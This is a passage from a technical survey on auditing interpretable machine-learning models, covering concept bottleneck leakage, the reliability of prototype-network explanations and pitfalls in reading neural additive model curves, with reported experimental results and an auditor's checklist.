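At the highest setting, label accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D falls to about the level of the hard model. Therefore, nearly all of the ordinary CBM's success on these two tasks came from information outside the concepts. On CUB, the same setting lowers label accuracy by only four points and average concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%.

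In the Shapes3D column, the model at low γ identifies the shape every time, whereas the hard model is right 29.7% of the time. The low-γ model's scores must therefore carry the label itself. An auditor who tests only for the hidden factors, which are the colors of the floor and walls, would miss this. The scores reveal little about those colors, so the model looks nearly free of leakage.

Small leaks can also add up. If an encoder centers a score at 3.1 for one label and 2.9 for the other, the best guess from that noisy score is right only 54% of the time, and the penalty is just 0.005γ. But if 100 scores have the same shift and independent noise, a head that adds them up is right 84% of the time.

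On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the highest γ lowered label accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5% but lowered the hidden-factor figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images. They also note that a developer can't normally measure hidden factors when choosing γ, and suggest substitutes such as the Oracle Impurity Score, which varies a lot between repeated computations.

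### Confining leakage to some decisions

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) lets soft scores into some decisions and records where they enter. The method first fits a decision tree to the true concepts. Each leaf holds a group of examples that hard concepts can't usefully divide further. For each leaf, the method then fits a second tree, which may also use the soft scores of the concepts on the path to that leaf. Both trees have the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so any new split must come from information in the soft scores. The amount of leakage is the drop in label entropy from the new split.

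On a set of handwritten sixes, eights and nines, the first tree had 15 leaves, and splits on soft scores extended three of them. In one leaf, a split on the score for "large length" gained 0.23 bits and raised label accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo used scores from a jointly trained encoder, the split in the same leaf gained 0.97 bits, and accuracy reached 80.7%. An auditor can see which decisions rely on leaked information and tell the user to treat those decisions with more caution.

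In one CUB example, the hard concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. A reader can follow that rule but can't tell from it what in the photograph affected the probability.

Confining the leakage loses most of the accuracy it adds. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, the hard tree reached 46.5% label accuracy and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree allowed to use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%. The inspection is also incomplete, because the second tree uses soft scores only for concepts that the first tree split on. In the four-score example, the true concept is unrelated to the label, so the first tree gains nothing by splitting on it, and the method would miss a score that reveals the label completely. With large datasets, the combined tree may become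 too big to read.

### Giving the extra information its own path

The side channel of Havasi and colleagues is meant to keep the extra information out of the named concepts, without limiting how much of it there is. Their encoder also predicts unnamed yes-or-no concepts, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. During training, the head receives the true values of the named concepts along with the unnamed ones, so the named concepts can't carry leaked information while the head is learning.

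The design also makes it possible to measure what the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. In the coin-toss example the concept supplies 1 of the label's 2 bits, so completeness is 0.5. To estimate this score, they train a small network to guess the unnamed concepts from the named ones. The same network lets a user switch the side channel off, by replacing what the encoder saw in the image with a guess based only on the named concepts.

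Havasi and colleagues also withheld some of the concepts. With the side channel on, the model was as accurate as a joint soft model, and with it off, as accurate as a hard model that had no side channel. On the hospital records, corrections still helped as much as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, they were weaker only when the model had one or two groups of named concepts. Corrections could have failed, because 100 unnamed bits are far more than the head needs to tell 200 species apart. The unnamed concepts still have no meaning that a person can check.

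### The case against any leakage

On the strict view, people can neither rely on a leaking model's explanations nor safely correct it. Havasi and colleagues argue that a supervisor can never be sure whether a model predicts a concept because it is likely to be present or because the score encodes something else.

Both problems appear in the biopsy example of Parisini and colleagues, where the score for tumor grade also encodes metastases, the spread of the cancer. Suppose the score for "high grade" is 0.6 for a high-grade tumor that hasn't spread and 0.9 for one that has. The head learns to recommend surgery at 0.6 and chemotherapy at 0.9. A clinician who reads the explanation for the second patient will think the tumor's grade determined the recommendation, when the spread did. If a pathologist then confirms that the first patient's tumor is high-grade and sets the score to 1, this accurate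 correction makes the recommendation worse by changing it from surgery to chemotherapy.

A hard model avoids this failure, but it cannot represent the metastases, so it gives both patients the same recommendation, which will be wrong for one of them.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from that second problem. Concept annotations are expensive, and designers can rarely list in advance every concept a task needs. Even models with long machine-generated concept lists tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that those lists are also incomplete. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't match an ordinary network's accuracy, and its concepts can't fully explain the label. He concludes that developers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

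He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where R stands for all the residual parts together. It requires them to contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. The second condition, localization, is

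I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where −i means "all concepts except i". It requires what concept i contributes to the label to sit in the part that a correction changes. In the biopsy example, evidence of metastases would go into the residual, and correcting the grade would not disturb it.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint training objective:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

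The notation g(x | C := c) means the encoder's output after someone has replaced every concept with its true value. The term is therefore the label error after a full correction. If a correction supplies exactly the true concepts and leaves the residual unchanged, the lowest value it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), so minimizing the term maximizes the information in the residual, which is sufficiency. The term doesn't directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization emerges anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

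His main experiment used 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. With so few, several leaky models hardly improved when he corrected their concepts, including concept embedding models trained without random corrections and a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabeled activations beside its named concepts. Adding L_int to the training made them all respond to corrections. The hybrid model then compared as follows with an independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage:

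| | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid model was also more accurate on average over the whole series of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, using L_int and overwriting 22 of its internal values with true concepts during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. He found similar trends on four other tasks. But when a correction overwrites the whole score, as in an ordinary joint CBM, it leaves no residual to preserve. On an animal dataset with 9 of its 85 concepts, ordinary joint CBMs trained with L_int lost some of their initial accuracy as he corrected them.

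To test whether the hybrid model uses concepts the way a readable model does, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in each model's head for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of the five with the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. He asks why the hybrid model should not count as interpretable if the independent one does.

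One model classifies 73.3% of the test images correctly and the other 47.6%, so they must give different answers on at least a quarter of the images. But an auditor who read only the largest weights would think the models reason almost identically. The 500 unlabeled activations may each have a small weight, but together they can change the decision.

The claim that no model can explain itself fully when concepts are missing combines two kinds of explanation. A hard CBM with an incomplete concept list can explain why its head recommended a treatment, because the recommendation depends only on the yes-or-no answers that the clinician sees, but it can't explain why the patient needs that treatment. An auditor usually needs the first kind of explanation, which leakage removes.

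Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, such as the word "portable" on an x-ray, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. It is a central problem for an auditor looking for hidden behavior, because L_int rewards the residual for carrying anything in the image that predicts the label in the training data, including shortcuts.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

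L_int measures a model after someone has corrected every concept, but a radiologist with 50 concepts on the screen may correct only two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper is partly a test of his own proposal.

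They first prove, using a small example, that sufficiency and localization don't make corrections safe. A known concept C and a missing factor U are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the label is Y = C + 10U. The residual records only whether U equals the *predicted* concept. As long as nobody changes the prediction, the head can recover U exactly.

Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the label is 1, but the encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept. The residual records "same", so the head decodes U as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the residual still records "same", so the head decodes U as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10. If the encoder makes this kind of mistake in 1% of cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localization holds exactly, and sufficiency fails by only 0.08 bits. If Verghese and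 colleagues make encoder mistakes rarer and the missing factor more important, they can bring sufficiency as close to perfect as they like while the harm from correcting the concept grows without limit.

The proof covers the two conditions but not L_int, which would penalize this head heavily. Espinosa Zarlenga had also cautioned that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the head.

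The experiments do test L_int. Verghese and colleagues chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's annotations of individual images. For each set they trained three hybrid CBMs and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They call a path harmful if the average label loss rises above its starting value at any point before the last correction.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest rise along the way | Harmful paths | Label accuracy |
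|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss only | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | not stated | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

L_int worked for the case it measures, since correcting every concept now reduced the loss slightly. But on nine out of ten correction paths, the model was worse at some intermediate stage than before any correction. This harm was more common for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained.

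The last row adds a second training term,

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse. During training, the method samples corrections at random stages. It lets the term adjust the residual and the head but not the concept predictions, since the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately. The term reduced the largest rise by 93%, yet half of the paths remained harmful. Average squared concept error was 0.141 with the joint loss only, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both terms.

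These harms are small on average. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. The count of harmful paths includes even slight rises. But an average can hide a large error on a few images, as in the coin-toss proof, where 99% of cases are unaffected. Verghese and colleagues also point out that people don't correct concepts at random. A clinician might always start with the same two concepts, and an auditor should test that order.

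### Which aims survive leakage

The dispute is partly about what a concept model is for. If the aim is accuracy, leakage helps whenever the concepts are incomplete, at least on data that resemble the training data. If users also need to correct the model, the experiments with L_int show that they can correct a leaky one, though its developer should test partial as well as complete corrections. Neither training term makes the model's reasons easier to reconstruct.

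If a developer rebuilds the biopsy model with a residual and trains it with both terms, the residual holds the evidence of metastases, and correcting the grade doesn't change it. The model recommends chemotherapy for the patient whose cancer has spread, and it keeps recommending surgery for the other patient when the pathologist confirms a high grade. Both recommendations are right, but the clinician sees the same concepts for both patients, and nothing on the screen explains why the treatments differ. The screen would look the same if the residual had picked up the hospital's name instead of the metastases.

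With a switch like the one in the side-channel model of Havasi and colleagues, the clinician could at least find out which patients this affects by running the model once with the residual and once without it. If the two recommendations agree, the named concepts are enough to produce the answer. A difference means that something outside the list changed the recommended treatment, so the clinician knows to look for it before acting.

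## Checking whether prototypes mean what they show

Unlike a concept model, which gives the reader a name to compare with the image, a prototype network shows two matched image patches and leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. The auditor has to find out whether the network matched them for the reason a person would assume.

### From patches to a decision

A prototype network encodes the patches of an image, scores the closest match for each prototype, and adds up the weighted scores. An auditor can check the last step exactly. The scores themselves are harder to check, because they measure the distance between two vectors in the encoder's space, while the auditor compares two pictures by eye. In the sparrow example, the similarity scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Nobody can tell by looking at two sparrow heads whether 0.02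 is right. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, points out that an auditor can't tell from the score whether a patch's color, its shape, or neither mattered.

The display may also leave out most of the sum behind a decision. Many networks show only the ten strongest of up to 2,000 prototypes. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) kept only the ten strongest prototypes and checked whether the decision stayed the same. For ProtoPool, a variant in which species share prototypes, the decision stayed the same in only 12% of cases, and in 39% when they kept 100 of its 202 prototypes. ProtoPNet needed far fewer prototypes to reach its usual decisions.

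*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) states that the pictures would be a real explanation if the network scored two patches as similar exactly when a person would. It then shows that the network can score patches as similar when a person would not, and as different when a person would find them similar.

### Matches that move and matches that vanish

Hoffmann and colleagues started with photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The predicted species stayed the same, but a prototype showing a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases with one encoder and 93.0% with another. These figures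 count a move to any other place in the image, including places less implausible than the stomach.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had already run a similar test on an earlier prototype network for handwritten digits. They altered a 2 so that its closest prototype was a 0, while the network still classified it as a 2. They could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, compared with about 3% for the bird images. They traced the weakness to the encoder, because the designers of such models had required only the stage after it to be stable.

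Adversarial training, or training on deliberately altered images, is a partial remedy. It reduced the attack's success rate on the birds from 99.5% to 34.0% with the first encoder and from 93.0% to 27.0% with the second. But accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

Even without an attacker, a network can also give very different similarity scores to patches that look the same to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs after heavily compressing those of 100 of the 200 species. Such a mixture can happen when a dataset combines several sources. With one encoder, the network identified 80.2% of test birds when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8% when none were compressed. Similarity scores also dropped sharply for patches that look the same to a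 person with and without compression. The network had learned to use compression marks as evidence of the species, but its explanations showed ordinary pictures of bird parts.

For an auditor, this is the more worrying result, because images from different hospitals and cameras differ in similar ways. The problem was also easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, so that compression no longer indicated the species, accuracy was 76.3% on uncompressed photographs and 74.7% on the mixture. The similarity scores became more stable, but not completely stable.

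### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes rather than the photographs. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer, so the vector for each patch also draws on the other patches. In one version, they replaced the stored bird patches with patches from photographs of cars. In another, for comparison, they used patches from photographs of bird species that are not in CUB. The table gives the share of CUB test birds that each version identified correctly.

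| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 (12 million parameters) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small (22 million) | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny (5 million) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The replacement lowered the network's score by 1.5 points with the best encoder, and cars worked as well as unfamiliar birds. It lowered the smallest network's score by 6.7 points. In one of the resulting explanations, the main reason for identifying a least auklet is that its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

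A prototype can be a useful reference point without being an example of anything. On a flat map, the distances from three points that aren't in a line determine a position, whatever is at those points. Similarly, distances from 129 suitable prototypes determine a vector of 128 numbers. The ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had 2,000 prototypes and vectors of 128 or 256 numbers. These networks keep only the best match for each prototype, so the scores don't determine every patch's vector, but they still give the classification layer a lot of information.

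Ordinary training can also produce prototypes that help classify images without resembling what they match. Davoodi and colleagues trained a network called TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats and dogs with a single prototype for each. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes looked very different from the patches they matched. This can happen because a patch only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six. If the right prototype is at distance 9 and the next closest is at 10, the answer is correct even though the patch is far from all of them.

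The car experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the original bird prototypes were meaningful, since accuracy would be nearly the same with car doors as prototypes. The bird prototypes may still have been meaningful. Anyone would notice the cars, but most people would not notice prototypes from the wrong species of bird, particularly if the display shows only small patches.

### How people read the matches

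Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, affects how people interpret even the car prototypes. One prototype matches black wings with black car doors, and a reader soon concludes that it "detects black". Baniecki and Biecek warn that this is only a guess about what the network learned, and that people guess in the same way when the prototypes are birds.

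*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 50 online participants for each test. In one test, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four unnamed species and tried to choose the correct one. The study covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and Grad-CAM, a heat map added afterwards to an ordinary network.

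| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose the right species of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

(The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly.)

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and rejected 27% of its correct ones. If a ProtoPNet were right 80% of the time and a user accepted its predictions at these rates, about 15% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% if the user accepted everything. When participants had to choose among four species, the heat map from an ordinary network helped them more than either prototype network did.

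Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, or practically zero. For ProtoPNet, they compared rankings and found no significant relationship, but the reported significance levels imply only about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. They had simplified both explanations for the study, and the participants were not bird experts.

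Davoodi and colleagues object that people use fine-grained rating scales differently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles often include more than the area that matched. They outlined the matching area more precisely and asked simpler questions about six prototype networks. Participants found that 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptably showed an identifying feature, but judged only 40.4% of its matches to be similar. TesNet did best, at 95.2% and 43.0%. A prototype can therefore show a beak clearly even if the network matches it to things that aren't beaks.

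In the same study, participants correctly predicted 96.0% of ProtoPNet's decisions from its explanations. This is compatible with the poor similarity results because each prototype came with a number that stood for its species. A participant could pick the number that appeared most often near the top of the list without looking at the pictures. The researchers had also left out images for which the ten strongest prototypes didn't reproduce the network's decision. The 96.0% is therefore evidence that people can follow the voting, which was already transparent.

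Newer networks differ in how well people can use them. *DisParQ* (2026) compared its own prototypes with those of two other methods in a study with 120 participants. People answered correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ's prototypes, 60% with those of PIP-Net, an older network, and 52% with those of the third method. On PartImageNet, the most varied of the three datasets, participants rated the prototypes of all three methods as similarly inconsistent.

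Human judgment of prototypes is also noisy. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), final-year medical students answered yes-or-no questions about prototypes taken from heart recordings. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They preferred prototypes from the model that predicted slightly less accurately, perhaps because training for accuracy favors patterns that separate diagnoses over patterns that doctors recognize as typical.

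### Testing where a match comes from

When a network draws a box around a bird's head, people assume that the score came from inside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this by changing only the pixels outside the box. They search for the changes that lower the strongest prototype's score the most, and report the average of

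(score before − score after) / score before.

The result would be 0% if only the inside of the box mattered. For ProtoPNet it was 23.7%, and the changes lowered the model's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%.

They also tried two repairs. One covers random rectangles in the training images with gray or noise. The other hides everything outside the box and penalizes the network if its similarity map changes. Together, they reduced the fall in the score from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%. The penalty increases training time by about 40% because each image passes through the network twice. Random covering adds almost no time. By itself, it reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, so a developer has little reason to leave it out.

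*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) applies a stricter test to networks with vision transformers. The test encodes each explained region separately, with all the other patches removed, so that the region's vector can't contain information from elsewhere in the image. Under this test, the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a vision transformer encoder fell from 82.9% to 42.6% on CUB, and ProtoViT's fell from 82.5% to 0.7%.

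Part of this collapse probably occurs because the encoder was never trained on isolated patches. When Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers with isolated regions, accuracy recovered to 54.3% and 15.4%. The choice of region also matters, since ProtoViT reached 44.8% when they replaced its regions with the object parts their own method finds. They also ran a simpler test that avoids isolation, painting over a region with the image's average color and measuring how much of its evidence remained. In both networks, the painted-over regions retained more than 80% of their original evidence.

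They then built a classifier that encodes each part of the bird alone and gives pairs of parts a separate, visible contribution. It identified 91.9% of the birds, compared with 92.6% when the same network could mix information among all the parts. After they painted over a part, 5.9% of its evidence remained, which could only have come from the painted area. Isolating the parts therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if the designers plan for it. It guarantees where the evidence comes from, but a head may still match because of its color or compression marks.

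If a dataset records the positions of body parts, an auditor can also check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines a consistency score that compares the parts inside the matched area across images. On CUB, Tomczyk and colleagues measured consistency scores of 2.5 out of 100 for ProtoPNet, 30.0 for ProtoViT and 67.8 for their own classifier.

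### Changing what a prototype is

Other repairs are meant to make the encoder measure similarity more as a person would. Before PIP-Net learns to classify, it learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. This contrastive pretraining should keep patches that look different to a person from matching the same prototype, but it can only include alterations that the developer thought of.

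PIP-Net also skips projection, the step in which ProtoPNet and ProtoViT replace each prototype with the vector of a real patch. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that their replacement of birds with cars therefore doesn't work on PIP-Net, although they did plant hidden triggers in it. Without projection, a prototype has no picture of its own, so the display shows the patches that activate it most in a chosen set of images. The choice of images affects what a reader thinks the prototype means.

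PIP-Net's designers also intended it to abstain when an image is unlike its training data. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behavior when they gave photographs of birds to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone x-rays. The networks never abstained, and they treated about 65% of the birds as familiar kinds of input.

People can also correct and align a network's prototypes with ProtoPDebug, a method that uses human feedback. Baniecki and Biecek suggest it as a possible defense against manipulation but do not test it. It should work well for a prototype that obviously shows background, but it can't help with one that shows a convincing head and matches for the wrong reason, unless the person has other evidence that something is wrong.

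Baniecki and Biecek prefer concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. They argue that labeled concepts are harder to fake than prototypes, because a person can compare "yellow crown" with the photograph and see that it's wrong, while a pair of similar-looking patches gives them nothing definite to check. They did not test this by attacking a concept model, and a concept's score can leak information even when its label is correct.

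People also have to make the comparison. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants used named concepts to distinguish two species of sparrow, but most of the time they didn't check the concepts. They interacted with 33% of the concepts that differed from the annotations and 5% of those that agreed. The annotations were class-level, so some of the concepts that differed may have been correct. Of the 86 participants who could interact with the concepts, 30 never did.

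### A checklist for prototype networks

An auditor with access to the network and its images can run four tests:

1. Perturb the matched patch. Change its color, sharpness and compression one at a time and record the score after each change, which shows what the match depends on. Then paint over the patch. If most of the score remains, the evidence comes from elsewhere in the image. Repeating the changes on a patch of the same size elsewhere shows how much any disturbance affects the score.

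2. Swap the image set used to display the prototypes. Ask someone to name each prototype from the training patches that match it best, then find its best matches in new images of the same kind. If the name no longer fits, the first set of pictures was misleading. An unrelated set, such as cars for a bird classifier, shows how high a score can be when the name can't possibly apply.

3. Test inputs from outside the training distribution. These should include unrelated images, which the network ought to reject or give low scores, and familiar subjects from a different camera, hospital or file format. A large drop in accuracy after a change that people can barely see suggests that the network relies on something its prototypes don't show.

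4. Compare the similarity scores with human judgment. Show several people pairs of patches without species names or scores, include pairs that the network considers dissimilar, and report how well the people agree with one another as well as with the network. If there are too many pairs, automatic measures of visual similarity can cover the rest. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two of them, LPIPS and DISTS, but describes them as imperfect substitutes for human judgment, so the auditor should first check them against the pairs that people have rated.

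## Reading the curves of a neural additive model

The curves of a neural additive model describe its computation exactly, but people can still draw wrong conclusions from them. Two curves may cancel each other out in all the available data, a plot may miss a narrow jump, and a curve may reflect the effect of something other than the feature on its axis.

### What additivity rules out

Choose two features of an additive model and hold the rest fixed. Let a and a′ be two values of the first feature, and b and b′ two values of the second. The raw output, before any threshold or conversion to a probability, satisfies

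f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′) = 0,

because the baseline and every curve value appear as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. Changing the first feature from a′ to a therefore shifts the output by the same amount whatever the second feature is. A combination of two values has no effect on the raw output beyond the effects of the two values separately.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proves the converse, that a model is additive if the identity holds for each feature against all the others together, at every choice of values. A deeper KAN generally fails this test because its stacked one-variable functions let features interact. The test needs only four model outputs, so an auditor can run it without seeing the weights. One result clearly different from zero disproves a vendor's claim that a model is additive, but zeros at the tested points don't rule out interactions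 elsewhere. Derivatives are a poor substitute for this test because they can miss interactions. The mixed second derivative of max(0, a + b − 1) is zero everywhere except along one line, but the four-point test with the values 0 and 1 gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Di Cecco also uses the average squared result of the test as a training penalty for ordinary networks. On California house prices, a light penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. A vendor could plot curves for such a network by varying one feature and holding the others at their averages, but the curves would not show the remaining interaction. Under a stronger penalty, networks trained on six datasets kept between 1.6% and 26% of the interaction found in unpenalized ones. The penalty covers only points made by swapping values between training examples. Di Cecco makes no claim about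 other inputs, and someone planting a trigger would probably put it there.

### A threshold brings combinations back

Suppose the baseline is −3 and each of two features adds 2 when present. The model outputs "yes" when the total is at least 0.

| Features present | Raw output | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% | No |
| One | −1 | 26.9% | No |
| Both | +1 | 73.1% | Yes |

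The raw outputs pass the four-point test, since 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The decisions, written as 1 and 0, fail it, since 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The threshold turns the sum into the rule "both features must be present". Probabilities also fail the test, because the second feature adds 22 percentage points without the first and 46 with it. An auditor who receives only probabilities should convert them to log-odds before testing.

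Both steps of +2 are on the plots, so a reader who also knows the baseline and the threshold can work out the rule. The model still can't represent some rules, such as "exactly one of the two". That rule requires outputs of at least 0 when only one feature is present and below 0 when both or neither are, but by the identity the two pairs of outputs must have the same sum.

With many features, the combinations that decide the outcome are harder to spot. Forty curves that each vary by only 0.1 look almost flat, but together they can move the total by 4, as much as the two features above. Conversely, a third feature that adds 0.5 in this example would have a visible curve but never change a decision, because the totals −3, −1 and +1 would become −2.5, −0.5 and +1.5.

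Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that deciding whether a feature can ever change a classifier's answer is coNP-complete when each feature has a fixed list of possible values, whatever kind of curve the model uses. No known method solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, so this check may take a very long time. With continuous features, the problem can be solved quickly for spline curves but is still coNP-complete for neural ones.

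### Jumps between plotted points

Software usually draws a curve by computing it at evenly spaced values and joining the points. Consider this curve, in which r(z) = max(0, z) is a ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks:

f(x) = 3000 · [r(x − 0.500) − 2r(x − 0.501) + r(x − 0.502)].

A feature's curve could be zero everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it rises to 3 and falls back. A plot with points at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would show a flat line. If the rest of the model adds up to −2, an applicant with a value of 0.501 gets a "yes" that nobody reading the plot would expect.

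These models can learn narrow jumps like this. Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit called ExU to help the curves fit sharp changes, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can fit even random noise.

An auditor can completely rule out hidden jumps in a ReLU network with one input. The curve consists of straight pieces, and in a network with one hidden layer it can bend only where the input to some unit crosses zero. Here those points are 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The curve's values at these points and at the two ends of the range determine the whole curve, including its highest and lowest points.

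*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) extends this to deeper networks. Between two neighboring breakpoints of one layer, every input to the next layer changes linearly, so a division gives the point where each input crosses zero. The method adds those points to the list of breakpoints and moves on to the next layer. With l layers of d units, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ, so only deep networks can produce an unmanageable number. The computation often took seconds for networks with over 60,000 units.

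They applied the method to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The exact calculation along one line through its inputs revealed a stretch of "strong left" advice, inside a region of "weak left", that a sampled plot had missed. A line covers only a small part of that network's possible inputs, but a shape function has a single input, so the same calculation covers everything it can do.

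Smooth units such as GELU have no breakpoints, so for these networks an auditor can use a verifier. This is a program that proves bounds on a network's output over an interval. The auditor can split the interval until the bounds are tight enough.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, measured what can go wrong when people rely on samples. For a given decision, they look for the smallest set of features that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same however the other features vary within a set range. Additivity makes this search manageable. Suppose the decision changes if the total falls below zero. The total is 1, and three curves could lower it by at most 0.3, 0.6 and 2. The first two can lower it by only 0.9 together, so fixing the third feature is enough. But this calculation is only right if those three numbers are the true maximum drops.

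When 1,000 evenly spaced samples replaced each proof, only 31% of the explanations were correct on a credit dataset and 25% on another, FICO HELOC. The sampled explanations were also shorter, with 2.7 features instead of 3.8 on the first dataset and 3.0 instead of 5.6 on the second, so they looked better than the correct ones. On the first dataset, sampling took about 5 seconds per explanation and the proofs took 133. Some of the replaced proofs concerned the whole model, where 1,000 points cover very little, so not every failure comes from a jump in a single curve.

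A narrow jump may also be an innocent result of how missing values were filled in. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted additive models to intensive-care records and found a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a measure of how well patients take up oxygen. Staff usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop correctly describes that dataset, but at a hospital that measures everyone, the model would underestimate the risk for a sick patient whose true value is 332. A spline model was too smooth to represent the drop and instead underestimated the risk from about 300 to 600, which hid the problem.

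### Curves that cancel in the data

Suppose a hospital copies each patient's age into two fields, so x₁ = x₂ in all its data. Adding any function g to the first curve and subtracting it from the second changes the prediction by g(x₁) − g(x₂), which is zero for every patient. But at the point (1, 0), g(x) = 5x changes the prediction by g(1) − g(0) = 5, which is enough to reverse most decisions. Such a point could arise if one field stopped updating and the software filled in a zero.

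No test on the hospital's own data can reveal this, because models that differ only in g make identical predictions there. The curves show it, since one rises steeply and the other falls steeply. But a reader may mistake them for two real and opposite effects, or may notice that they cancel and wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

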